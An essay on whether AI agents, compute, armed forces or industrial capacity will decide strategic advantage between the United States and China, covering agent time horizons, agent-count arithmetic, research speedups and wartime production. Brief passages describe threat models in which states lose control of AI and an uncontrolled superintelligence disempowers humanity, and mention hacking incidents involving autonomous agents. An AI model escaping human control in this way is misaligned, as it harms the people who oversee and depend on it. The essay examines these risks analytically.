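# AI agents, armed forces and industrial capacity as sources of strategic advantage between states

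## AI agents, armed forces and the meaning of strategic advantage

A strategic advantage is a lasting edge that lets one state obtain outcomes a rival opposes, through war, threats or economic power. Historians and military planners have usually attributed it to armies, navies and factories, and since 1945 also to nuclear weapons. Some analysts now add AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps with little human direction, usually with software tools. A few of these analysts expect agents to matter more than all the other sources, but others strongly disagree.

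Most writing on this question focuses on the United States and China. In *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, Adam Segal writes that the United States had about 75 percent of the world's GPU cluster performance as of May 2025, and China about 15 percent. Companies train and run AI models on these chips, so if chips were the only limit, the United States could run roughly five times as many agents as China. China, however, builds far more ships and has a larger manufacturing sector.

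In a simplified case, one state runs five times as many AI agents as its rival, while the rival has more ships, more artillery shells and more factories to replace its losses. Analysts will disagree about which state is ahead. One will choose the first state because its agents could soon design weapons that make the rival's ships useless. Another will choose the second because agents do not themselves stop shells, and the second state can keep fighting for years. A third will want to know how each army uses its software before choosing.

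### Agents, drones and autonomous weapons

People who argue about AI and strategic advantage often use "military AI" to mean several different things, then treat evidence about one as evidence about another.

An AI agent consists of a model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and runs it in a loop of acting, receiving the result and acting again. An agent can write code, search a network or plan a delivery schedule. It can affect the physical world only through machines it controls or people who act on its output. The number of agents a state can run at once depends on its inference compute, the computing power available for running trained models rather than training new ones.

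An autonomous weapon is a physical weapon that selects and attacks targets without further human action. It need not contain an AI agent. Israel's Harpy, an autonomous weapon designed in the late twentieth century, circles over an area until it detects an enemy radar and then dives into it, but its software is nothing like an AI agent. A drone is an uncrewed vehicle, and a human pilot often steers it the whole way. Targeting software sorts through images and intercepted signals and proposes targets to an officer, who decides whether to attack them.

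A recent dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, shows why the distinctions matter in practice. According to Segal, the two clashed in late 2025 and early 2026 over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk. US forces were using Claude to support operations in Iran at the time. That use is compatible with the dispute because a model can support a military operation without choosing targets.

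These categories overlap at the earlier stages of research and production. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) lists the military uses that believers in very advanced AI expect, including autonomous drone swarms, bioweapons, the automation of key industries, and cyberattacks that disable a rival's ability to retaliate. Of these four, an agent in a data centre could carry out only the cyberattacks, because the others require somebody to build something physical first.

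### What counts as an advantage

Chips and ships are resources. An outcome is what a rival ends up doing, or not doing, because of them. The United States had more of almost every resource than North Vietnam and still did not get the outcome it fought for. So a 75 percent share of GPU performance does not settle who would get their way in a crisis, and neither does a count of shipyards. (How to measure national power in the first place is a dispute of its own.)

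What counts as an advantage also depends on the outcome a state wants. To win a war, it has to defeat the rival's forces within the time the war lasts, so the weapons it has on the first day matter a great deal. Deterring a war takes less, because the rival only has to expect that it would lose more than it would gain by attacking. This is why a weak state with nuclear weapons can deter a much stronger one. Outgrowing a rival requires no fighting, though it usually takes decades. RAND, a US research organisation, uses "decisive economic advantage" for the extreme case, an economic lead that reinforces itself until the follower can no longer contest it.

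A large lead in AI agents could therefore be almost no help to a state in a war next spring but still give it a large advantage over twenty years, if it makes the state's economy grow faster. Some of the disagreement about the United States and China is probably between people considering the near term and people considering the long term.

The most ambitious term in the debate is "decisive strategic advantage". The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who popularised it in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, defines it as a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. A leader could have this advantage without using it to rule. Bostrom uses a separate term, "singleton", for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. In military terms, according to Amadori and colleagues, the leader could neutralise any adversary quickly, with little or no harm to itself, and could then forcibly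 stop every other AI programme so that nobody catches up.

Bostrom's definition, an advantage large enough to achieve world domination, is extremely hard to meet. It is doubtful that the United States met it even as the only nuclear power, from 1945 to 1949. A state can fall far short of it and still hold an advantage that shapes borders and trade for a generation. Showing that AI agents are unlikely to bring world domination therefore does not establish that they will bring little advantage, though critics sometimes draw that conclusion.

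### What agents can do alone

The best-known measurements come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and publishes its results in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In most cases, it defines a task's length as the average time taken by those who succeed. Agents then attempt each task six times, and METR fits a curve that relates an agent's chance of success to task length. The agent's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives it a 50 percent chance of success.

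The curve is logistic in the logarithm of task length, so it has the form

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50 percent horizon and β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. At t = h the chance is one half. Setting p to 0.8 gives an 80 percent horizon of h divided by 4^(1/β), which is always shorter.

Anyone who wants to rely on an agent needs to know how much shorter its time horizon is at higher levels of reliability. METR put the 50 percent horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model it added to its chart in May 2026, at 16 hours or more. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reads the same model's 80 percent horizon off METR's chart as 4 hours. If both figures lie on one curve, β is 1, and the formula implies a horizon of about 50 minutes at 95 percent reliability and about 10 minutes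 at 99 percent. These last two numbers are extrapolations. METR does not report a 99 percent horizon because it would need many more short tasks to measure one accurately. Still, the 16-hour figure is a poor basis for planning when a commander needs an agent to succeed nearly every time.

The 16-hour figure is uncertain. When METR added Mythos Preview, it also posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. This is because only 31 of the 228 tasks that METR (2026) counted in this version of the suite take a person eight hours or longer, which leaves few tasks that a strong agent might fail.

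A horizon does not measure how long an agent can work unattended, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent also cannot necessarily do every task shorter than its horizon. METR put the horizon of an agent running GPT-5 at about 2 hours 17 minutes at the time. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, that agent always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

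METR explains that in a long task, each step depends on what the earlier steps turned up, as in debugging a complex system. A thousand separate one-hour problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because they could be split among a thousand workers. So a state with a million agents can do a million short jobs at once, but that doesn't mean they can run a submarine programme, because someone still has to divide the programme into pieces and notice when the pieces don't fit.

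*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a further update that METR published on 20 November 2026, presents new evaluations of public models. Relaying a report by The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task doubles roughly every 3.6 months. He does not give the reliability level behind the one-week figure, and he notes that most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, so the figure is safer to treat as rough. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, gives another reason to be careful with doublings. He recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for an AI barely rises between 2-minute and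 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

The update also tested judgment, and the agents did worse on it. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which cites MIT Technology Review. But Faisal reports that METR rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 as borderline on this task, while every model had clearly fallen short a year earlier.

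Internal figures from AI companies are less favorable than the benchmark results. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent. Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. The rate was 79 percent for monitoring training runs and 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users.

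Naam calculates from such data that the 80 percent horizon on real work is about 9 minutes at Google and, after he adjusts the figure upward, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. Part of that gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project. Naam mentions an estimate that a specialist may be up to ten times faster, which would leave a factor of three or four. That is still large enough to matter, and Naam finds that the gap is growing.

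All of these tasks come from software and AI research. They provide good evidence about cyber operations and AI development, weaker evidence about weapons design, and hardly any about running a war.

### Three views of what decides

The first view is that AI agents will determine which state has the strategic advantage. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the best-known version in 2024. He described an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI research and so speeds up its own progress. Once agents did most of that research, the state with the best agents would get better ones sooner, and a small lead would keep widening. The leader would then turn its agents to weapons, cyberattack and automated factories, and its rival's existing fleet would no longer matter. People who hold this view look first at compute and worry about a gap of a few months.

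On the second view, conventional forces, industrial capacity and nuclear weapons will continue to determine which states have the advantage. An agent produces information, which has no military effect until somebody builds, tests and deploys something based on it. Rivals can also copy or steal software far more quickly than they can build a shipyard. And a state that can retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack (a second strike) seems hard to coerce, however capable its opponent's software is. This view is weakest in assuming that factories will stay as slow and as dependent on people as they are now.

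The third view is that the result depends on how well a state uses both. Its supporters stress diffusion, the spread of a technology to rivals and through an economy or an army. If good models spread widely, having them first gives little advantage, and the gains go to states that retrain officers and rewrite procurement rules. Segal reports that middle powers such as India, Japan and South Korea hope for something similar in their economies. This view is too easy to confirm after the fact, because the winner of any war can be said to have used its resources better. To predict anything, its supporters need a way to measure skill beforehand.

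### How others divide the debate

In *Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power*, Webster (2025) groups people by how fast they expect AI to advance. Sprinters expect human-level AI soon and think the first country to get it will keep its lead, perhaps permanently. Webster counts the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic among them. Marathoners expect uneven progress across sectors and care more about adoption than about having the best model. Skeptics think human-level AI is decades away, if it comes at all, and compare the present boom to the dot-com bubble.

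Webster's scheme is most useful for showing how the camps would spend differently. A sprinter government might cut back or even scrap the next American fighter and attack submarine to pay for the race. Skeptics would put the money into shipbuilding and standoff weapons, which forces can fire from beyond the reach of enemy defences. Writing in August 2025, Webster preferred the marathoner approach for the time being, because a government can scale it up or down as evidence comes in and because he thought human-level AI unlikely in the near term. The growth in time horizons since then favours the sprinters somewhat, but the results on real work seem to fit the marathoners' view better.

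Amadori and colleagues group experts into three doctrines by the consequences they expect from AI. Under the dominance doctrine, the first actor to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly everything, gains a decisive strategic advantage. Under the extinction doctrine, people lose control of such a system and it destroys or permanently disempowers humanity. Under the replacement doctrine, AI takes over much human work without overturning the economic and geopolitical order.

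Neither scheme corresponds neatly to a division by source of advantage. A sprinter may believe that superhuman agents are two years away and still think factories will determine which states gain the advantage, because somebody must build what the agents design. A skeptic about human-level AI may think that today's modest tools will transform an army that uses them well. The replacement doctrine groups believers in industry with believers in skill, although they would give a defence ministry quite different advice.

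None of the three views corresponds to the extinction doctrine. If no state can control the most capable agents, no state gains an advantage from running them. People who argue about agents, fleets and skill nearly always assume that governments will keep control of what they deploy. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives some reason to question that assumption, as it mentions several high-profile hacking incidents involving autonomous agents in 2026.

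## The case that AI agents will decide

Leopold Aschenbrenner first made this case in full in 2024, in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay series Situational Awareness. He argues that chips will lead to AI agents, agents to faster research, and faster research to new weapons and factories. He writes that within a matter of years, armed forces without superintelligence would be "hopelessly outclassed".

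Other writers have since worked out parts of the argument in more detail, though few accept all of it. Someone can reject one step and accept the rest. For example, a person who doubts that robots will soon run factories can still expect agents to decide conflicts through cyberattacks.

### How chips become workers

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call AI chips the "currency of economic power" in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). A state's influence used to rest on its wealth and the size of its population. A government can't quickly increase its working-age population, but it can buy chips to run capable agents that do work that would otherwise take employees. A state's power would then depend on how good its agents are and how many chips it has to run them on.

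A simple formula gives the number of agents:

agents at once = accelerators × share used for agents × tokens per second per accelerator ÷ tokens per second per agent

An accelerator is a chip designed for AI work, usually a GPU. Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, on average a little shorter than a word. One accelerator can serve many agents at once, so the formula divides the accelerator's output by what a single agent needs.

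*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, roughly estimates that the United States has more than five million GPUs dedicated to AI. The other figures in this example are illustrative and have no source. Suppose that 10 percent of five million GPUs run agents, that each GPU produces 1,000 tokens per second, and that each agent needs 50 tokens per second. Ten million agents could then run at once. Working 168 hours a week, against about 40 for an employee, they would put in the hours of 42 million full-time workers, or about a quarter of the American labour force.

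A rate of 1,000 tokens per second is probably too high for the best models. Pruet and colleagues also write that American GPUs running the most sophisticated reasoning models could produce, in a single day, several times the text of all books ever written. If there are 130 million books of 100,000 tokens each and "several" means four, each GPU produces about 120 tokens per second, and the same formula gives only 1.2 million agents.

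Agents also fail. OpenAI's own estimate for October is that they succeed at 35 percent of research tasks of four to eight hours, which is a reasonable rate to assume for harder work. A person then has to check which tasks succeeded, and the last row of the table assumes that this takes half an hour for each eight-hour job.

| | At 1,000 tokens per second | At 120 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
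| Agents at once | 10 million | 1.2 million |
| Full-time workers with the same hours | 42 million | 5 million |
| After a 35 percent success rate | 15 million | 1.8 million |
| Full-time people needed to check the work | 2.6 million | 0.3 million |

Even the figures in the lower column represent a lot of labour, and they may be too low. The calculation counts an hour of an agent's work as an hour of a person's, although agents are often several times faster on tasks they can do. A government in an emergency could also devote far more than 10 percent of its chips to agents.

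However, the calculation assumes that there are millions of useful jobs that agents can do on a computer and in parallel. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month scenario of how AI might develop, makes this assumption openly. It compares its imagined agent of early 2026 to a scatterbrained employee who does well under careful management, and notes that managers can usually break a day's work into smaller pieces. The need for people to check agents' work suggests that a shortage of good managers could limit the use of agents before a shortage of chips does.

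Private companies own most of the chips, too, and use them to serve customers. Pruet and colleagues therefore suggest that governments track two quantities. National Inference Compute is the rate at which a country can keep producing tokens of a given quality. Compute Mobilization Latency is the time between deciding to use computing power for a national purpose and having it running. A state with five times as many chips as its rival, but a year's delay in redirecting them, may have no more agents than that rival during a three-month crisis.

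### Who can run more agents

In *Voltcraft*, a 2026 report on AI as industrial competition, Ryan Fedasiuk, a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, treats computing power as the centre of the contest. He told James Pethokoukis's newsletter, Faster, Please!, that August that good models are spreading and getting cheaper to run, but that anyone who wants to use them at scale still needs enormous numbers of "devices that turn electricity into tokens".

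Fedasiuk put American output of compute at about 20 times China's. He expects that by 2028 the United States will make about eight times as many chipsets as China, and that China could meet a third of its own demand. He warned that the ratio depends on whether one counts chips, the electric power they draw or the calculations they perform, so the two figures may not be directly comparable.

Other estimates of the gap are much smaller. China had about a seventh of American computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to tportal's *Kina pokušava sustići SAD u presudnoj utrci, no ključ drži*, a Croatian news report that draws on The Economist. The ratio is five to one based on Segal's shares of GPU cluster performance. Much of the difference probably arises because Fedasiuk counts what each country's companies produce, whereas the smaller ratios count what each country has installed, including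 China's many foreign chips. Tportal reports that Nvidia supplied about 90 percent of China's demand for AI processors until 2023. If China could import no more chips and the production figures held, its installed share would shrink over time.

A count of chips also understates the American lead if American chips are better. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, the best American AI chips are about five times as powerful as Huawei's best and will be seventeen times as powerful by 2027. Huawei partly makes up for this by linking chips together. According to tportal, its CloudMatrix system joins 384 of them to match Nvidia's strongest systems but uses about four times as much electricity. China can supply this extra electricity more easily than most countries because it builds power stations quickly.

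These ratios matter even if Chinese companies train models as good as American ones. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) points out that export controls have less effect on a single training run than on a whole country's supply of compute. A state short of chips can gather enough in one place to train an excellent model, but it can't then run ten million copies. A strong Chinese model is therefore not enough to show that the American advantage has gone.

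In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) expect AI infrastructure to shape the global balance of power and think democracies have only a short time to pull ahead. They write that the largest US technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters this year, or roughly 2 percent of American GDP. Spending on this scale shows that the companies expect customers, but it is much weaker evidence that AI agents will decide wars.

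Fedasiuk's concern is also mostly economic and political. He wants countries such as Singapore to install American chips before Chinese ones become a real alternative, because hardware brings developers, software and opportunities for espionage. *Voltcraft* therefore supports the claim that compute is a source of national power, but says little about whether agents would win a war. It also makes the case for agents look more dependent on industry than its supporters often admit, since somebody has to manufacture the chips and build the power stations.

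### How agents could speed up research

Aschenbrenner imagines billions of automated scientists and engineers, each smarter than the best human ones, inventing new technologies day and night. They would start with AI research, since better AI makes all other research easier.

Kokotajlo and colleagues describe a scenario in which AI speeds up AI research, modestly at first. In early 2026, the leading American company makes algorithmic progress 50 percent faster than it would without AI help. Algorithmic progress means better methods, which get more out of the same chips. At that speed, six months of progress takes four.

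Hendrycks and colleagues consider a more extreme version, in which one AI does world-class AI research at 100 times human speed and its owner copies it 10,000 times. In theory, the copies would equal a million researchers. But they then consider an overall speedup of only tenfold, which would fit a decade of AI development into a year.

If adding a million researchers speeds up research tenfold, the returns to research labour diminish severely. Suppose research speed grows as L^α, where L is the amount of research labour. If the million join a field of, say, 1,000 people, labour rises about a thousandfold. A tenfold speedup then means α is one third.

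With α at one third, a state that runs five times as many agents as its rival does research about 1.7 times as fast (the cube root of five), and one that runs twenty times as many does it about 2.7 times as fast. With α at 1, the same leads would make research five and twenty times as fast. Much of the disagreement about AI agents is therefore about the value of this exponent, which nobody has measured for weapons research. The formula also leaves out experiments, which use the same chips as the agents in AI research and need laboratories and test ranges in most other fields.

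Pruet and colleagues write that the case that AI will substantially advance science grows stronger with each day's results, but that very few measurements exist and there is no sound way to project them forward. They quote Microsoft's chief executive, who wants to compress 250 years of progress in chemistry and materials science into 25. They also quote the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who warn that AI could slow science by improving the predictions of wrong theories, so that researchers keep those theories for longer. Neither the goal nor the warning is evidence of how AI will affect science. Fedasiuk told Faster, Please! that people are still the bottleneck in many parts of AI development.

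Another reason to expect a lead in AI research to carry over to other fields is that abilities in mathematics, coding, writing and other tasks have tended to improve together. Pruet and colleagues conclude that if this continues, the group that reaches one important threshold first will reach many of them first. It is less clear that skill at writing code brings skill at designing a torpedo, which has to work when tested underwater.

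### How research could become weapons and factories

Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence would compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He compares this to an army going from horses and trenches to modern tanks in a couple of years, and to supersonic fighters and nuclear missiles a couple of years later. He expects drone swarms and robot armies, but thinks inventions that nobody can yet describe would matter more.

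Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two degrees of success. Under "subnuclear dominance", a state can subdue its rivals in most conflicts without upsetting nuclear deterrence, for example with a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys critical infrastructure or with much better drones. Under a "strategic monopoly", the nuclear balance also fails, leaving rivals at the leader's mercy. This corresponds closely to Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage. Subnuclear dominance requires much less and could still be very valuable.

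An example from Pruet and colleagues shows how faster research could undermine forces that a state has already paid for. They suppose that AI speeds up progress in undersea sensing tenfold from 2030. By 2040, the science would have advanced as far as it would have in a century at the old pace. The last of twelve planned Columbia-class submarines would not yet have made its first deployment, but the science of finding submarines would already be fifty years beyond what planners expected at the end of that submarine's life. The tenfold figure is an assumption, not a forecast, and a state would still have to turn the science into a working sensor network across an ocean.

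Aschenbrenner accepts that better designs need factories, but he claims that the state with the best agents will soon produce more than its rivals. He argues that once agents solve robotics, machines can do all physical labour, including building more robot factories. He finds it plausible that the leading state's economy would grow by tens of percent a year, enough for millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones.

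How soon the leader in AI would catch up with its rival depends on where each starts. Suppose, again only for illustration, that the leader begins with a third of its rival's factories, and that its output grows by 30 percent a year while the rival's grows by 5 percent. The leader catches up after about five years, since 3 × (1.05/1.30)^5 is close to 1. Even such fast growth would come too late for a war in the first few years, and the five years begin only once the robots work. A rival with more factories could also use copied or stolen designs to start its own growth from a higher base.

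Aschenbrenner concedes that the limits of science and "many frictions" could slow things down. But he argues that a decisive advantage does not require miracles, and points to the 1991 war in which a US-led coalition beat Iraq with a technological lead of a few decades. He also thinks nuclear weapons would not save the weaker side. Both claims are open to serious challenge, particularly because a rival that sees the new weapons coming has time to change its own forces, and Aschenbrenner takes little account of what it might do.

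Cyberattack would avoid most of the delay, because software needs no production line. In testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, Jim Mitre, who directs RAND's work on global and emerging risks, asked what the government would do if a company announced a model that could supply the equivalent of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 percent of people (Mitre, 2025, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*). He thought such a system might make possible a "splendid first cyber strike" that exploits weaknesses all over an enemy's defences. The table above suggests that the United States could already run a million agents. Making them as good as Mitre describes is harder, especially if an attack depends on thousands of steps that all have to work.

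Mitre also described a slower route, in which AI changes what armed forces are good at as they adopt it. It might help those who search for targets more than those who hide, or favour precise weapons over large numbers of cheap ones. It might also change whether central or decentralised command works better. Either state could gain from such shifts. A country that depends on a few large ships, for example, would be worse off if finding became easier than hiding, even if the advance came from its own laboratories.

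### How the race could go between two states

*AI 2027* is the best-known attempt to imagine the rivalry in detail. By mid-2026 in the scenario, China has about 12 percent of the world's AI compute, which it gets by smuggling banned chips, buying older ones and making its own, which are about three years behind the best. Its leading AI company is about six months behind the leading American one. China's leader then nationalises AI research. The companies start to share what they know in a collective, which gets almost half of the country's AI compute and a huge new data centre at a nuclear power plant.

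Theft is the other part of China's strategy. The American company can keep out ordinary criminals but not a determined state. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that China's research would go nearly 50 percent faster if it stole the company's best model.

They call much of the scenario guesswork, and it is best read that way. Its estimate of China's share of compute is fairly close to the 15 percent that Segal gives for May 2025. The nationalisation it describes looks less accurate so far. Speaking to Faster, Please! in August 2026, Fedasiuk described a looser arrangement, in which Chinese internet companies and cyber defenders share AI capabilities with one another.

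Aschenbrenner expected China to compete by building faster than the United States and stealing its algorithms. He wrote that the largest training cluster might need 100 gigawatts of power, and that China had added roughly as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total. He thought American algorithms might be worth as much as a cluster 10 or even 100 times larger, but that someone could explain the key ones in an hour's call and that the laboratories' security made theft easy. This is an odd position for someone who expects a lead of months to be decisive, because if a rival can wipe out that lead with one theft, espionage and security matter as much as agents do.

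His forecasts about chips now look too favourable to China. In 2024 he judged Huawei's chips only two to three times worse than Nvidia's for the same money, and saw a reasonable chance that China would make them at large scale within a few years. Two years later, Fedasiuk still expected China to need another five or six years to make the most advanced chips at large scale.

Aschenbrenner has been more accurate about the role of government. He predicted that the US government would be drawn into "The Project", his name for a joint effort with the laboratories. Nothing so formal exists, but Fedasiuk told Faster, Please! that the government has used its contracts to push AI companies to form security partnerships and give it early access to their models.

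Hendrycks and colleagues start from many of the same premises but give nearly the opposite advice. They agree that superintelligence could give one state a strategic monopoly, so they expect rivals to attack that state's project before it succeeds. A giant data centre is easy to see from a satellite and hard to defend. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. They add that a state in a hurry would probably lose control of its own AI. If they are right, a state might need missiles, saboteurs and air defences to keep its lead in agents long enough to use it.

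### Looking further ahead than a rival

Most of the argument so far relies on new weapons. Pruet and colleagues describe a way agents could give one side an advantage with the forces it already has. They define a planning horizon as the number of successive decisions whose consequences a system can reliably work out, given realistic limits on time, compute and information.

Some military moves look good at first and turn out badly only much later. For example, an army might move its fuel supplies to a port closer to the front. Deliveries get faster, and each new decision makes the army depend more on that port. After six decisions, the enemy closes the port and the army is stranded. A staff that can look six decisions ahead would see this danger, but one that can look only five ahead would miss it. An enemy that can look six ahead can leave the port open on purpose so that the army comes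 to depend on it.

One side can therefore set a trap of depth k when its own horizon is at least k and its opponent's is shorter. If F(d) is the number of possible traps with depth d or less, and the two sides have horizons a and b, the better planner can set

F(a) − F(b)

traps that the other side cannot see.

Suppose 70 of the 100 possible traps in a campaign have a depth of exactly six. A side that looks six decisions ahead has at least 70 traps to use against a side that looks five ahead. If the horizons were four and three instead, the lead would still be one decision, but there might be only two or three traps to use. A small improvement in AI could therefore have an abrupt effect. Pruet and colleagues add that traps become worth setting once a state believes its rival is short-sighted, particularly when the state would gain a lot if the trap worked and lose little if it failed.

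Extra compute by itself adds little planning depth. A planner that checks all ten options at each decision needs ten times the compute to look one decision further, so five times the compute adds only about 0.7 of a decision. Good software can look further by skipping hopeless options, but each extra decision still multiplies the work. A large lead in chips might therefore produce a small lead in depth, which matters only if there are many traps that just the side with more chips looks far enough ahead to see.

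Pruet and colleagues report no test of the idea in a real or simulated campaign, and there are good reasons to doubt it would work so neatly. Chess players see the whole board, but commanders have to deal with wrong reports, bad weather and subordinates who misunderstand orders. If this uncertainty makes every forecast worthless after four decisions, a side with ten times the compute gains nothing by planning further ahead. Armies can also survive traps they can't foresee, for example by keeping reserves and never relying on a single port. The argument is more convincing for cyber operations and supply planning, where computers already hold much of the relevant information, than for a land battle.

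### What agents have changed so far

Pruet and colleagues estimate how much text five million GPUs can produce, but admit that output on this scale had not yet changed the foundations of national power when they wrote in February 2026. They suggest that either AI was not capable enough or people had not found the right ways to use it, much as factory owners at first used electricity only to replace their central source of mechanical power.

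All four authors work for OpenAI, which sells AI and benefits when governments regard it as vital to national power. Their forecasts therefore deserve some caution, but this admission is more believable because it goes against their employer's interest. It may already be out of date for cybersecurity. Fedasiuk told Faster, Please! that Anthropic's unveiling of Mythos that April probably alarmed China's national security establishment and frightened many people in the Trump administration. Neither reaction shows that AI has changed which state gets what it wants.

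The two explanations also call for different policies. If the models are too weak, it makes sense to build more data centres and wait for better models. But if people have not learned to use the models they have, a state could run ten million agents and gain very little until its ministries and armed forces change how they work.

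## The case that armed forces and industry will decide

People who hold this view can accept that AI agents will become very capable. They expect better software to improve weapons, but expect that states will still need to make them, move them into place and replace those the enemy destroys. Their four main arguments concern holding ground and sea lanes, replacing losses, the will to fight, and the politics that follow a victory.

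### Holding ground and sea lanes

An army takes territory by moving people and vehicles onto it. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientist James Fearon guesses that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would favour defenders once more than one state has it. AGI usually means AI that matches people at most useful tasks. Fearon expects it to favour defenders because better surveillance and targeting make it easier to hit anything in the open, and attackers have to cross open ground. He sees no reason why the same improvements should do more for the fire that attackers use to stop defenders from shooting.

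The argument for sea power starts from trade, since more than 80 percent of goods travel by ship, according to the OECD (2026), an organisation of mostly rich countries. The Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative think tank that wants a larger US military, says navies exist to secure access to markets and to influence events on land. Convoys still need ships to escort them, even if AI agents can plan their routes.

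The attacks on shipping in the Red Sea show how much physical force matters. From late 2023 the Houthis, an armed movement that controls much of northern Yemen, fired missiles and drones at merchant ships, and many shipping companies sent their vessels around the Cape of Good Hope instead. UNCTAD's *Review of maritime transport 2025* (2025) links a return to the Red Sea route to an easing of tensions in the region. The US Navy had far more firepower than the Houthis but could not quickly bring the traffic back.

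### Why a wonder weapon might disappoint

Aschenbrenner would answer that these are facts about present-day war, and that agents could invent something that makes them irrelevant. *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (Weisiger, 2025) considers such "wonder-weapons", including a cyberattack that disarms the enemy completely, sensors that make the whole battlefield visible, and machines that outthink human commanders. Weisiger, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, accepts that any of these would be a significant advantage but doubts that it would be decisive against a competent modern army.

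One reason is that intelligence helps less against an enemy who is deliberately unpredictable. Suppose an attacker can advance in the north or the south, and the defender can guard only one of them. A breakthrough is worth 3 to the attacker in the north and 1 in the south, and an attack on the guarded side gains nothing. If the attacker goes north with probability p, the expected gain is 3p when the defender guards the south and 1 − p when the defender guards the north. These are equal when p = 1/4, so an attacker who chooses at random with that probability gains 3/4 on average whichever side the defender guards, however intelligent the defender is.

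However, randomness only makes the choice unpredictable. Once the columns start to move, good sensors will find them, and a fast enough defender could still respond. Fearon makes the same point using the example of a general tossing coins, and claims only that AGI could not anticipate the attack before the order is given.

Weisiger also points out that brilliant victories have usually been gambles. Germany beat France in 1940 by deceiving the Allies about where the main attack would come. If the French and British had understood sooner and sent forces to the Ardennes, they might have surrounded the German army. An AGI might find the best gamble available, but that gamble could still fail.

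Enemies also respond to new weapons, as in Ukraine, where both sides have countered the growing use of drones with jamming and even netting. Any system that gives one side a large advantage becomes the other side's main target, and Weisiger argues that no system would reliably survive for long under modern firepower. An army that depended on AGI would therefore need a constant supply of new machines, and how fast factories could build them would limit what it could do.

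It is hard to prove any of this to someone who can always imagine a further invention. Fearon compares the debate to Calvinball, a comic-strip game in which the players make up the rules as they go along. But the two sides also disagree about how large a military lead agents would bring. Weisiger agrees that an army unprepared for modern battle should not fight an elite one, and cites the Iraq War. If agents compressed a century of military progress into a decade, China or the United States could end up in Iraq's position. Weisiger's reasoning is much more convincing if agents would bring a lead of a few years.

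### Replacing losses

The historian Paul Kennedy's *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987) is the best-known account of how production supports military power. Kennedy argued that, over five centuries, the military power of the leading states tended to rise and fall with their productive strength relative to their rivals. In long wars between great-power coalitions, the side with more productive resources usually won. He did not claim that the richer side wins every battle or every short war.

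The Pacific war illustrates this. In 1938 the United States had about 29 percent of world manufacturing output and Japan about 4 percent. The table shows how many military aircraft each produced, to the nearest thousand.

| | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 26,000 | 48,000 | 86,000 | 96,000 |
| Japan | 5,000 | 9,000 | 17,000 | 28,000 |
| Difference | 21,000 | 39,000 | 69,000 | 68,000 |

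Japan increased its output more than fivefold and cut the American lead from about five to one to less than four to one. It was still worse off, because the difference in numbers more than tripled. In 1944 the United States could have lost 68,000 more aircraft than Japan and added just as many to its fleet. (Many of its aircraft went to the war against Germany, and Japan was also short of fuel and trained pilots, so the table does not explain the outcome by itself.)

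One of the best examples of superior information winning a battle comes from the same war. In May 1942 American codebreakers learned that Japan planned to attack Midway. The US Navy positioned its carriers to meet the attack, and in early June it sank four Japanese carriers and lost one of its own. A lead in AI agents might produce more victories like this. But even if the United States had lost at Midway, it would probably still have outbuilt Japan by 1944. Japan had no realistic way to replace its four carriers in time.

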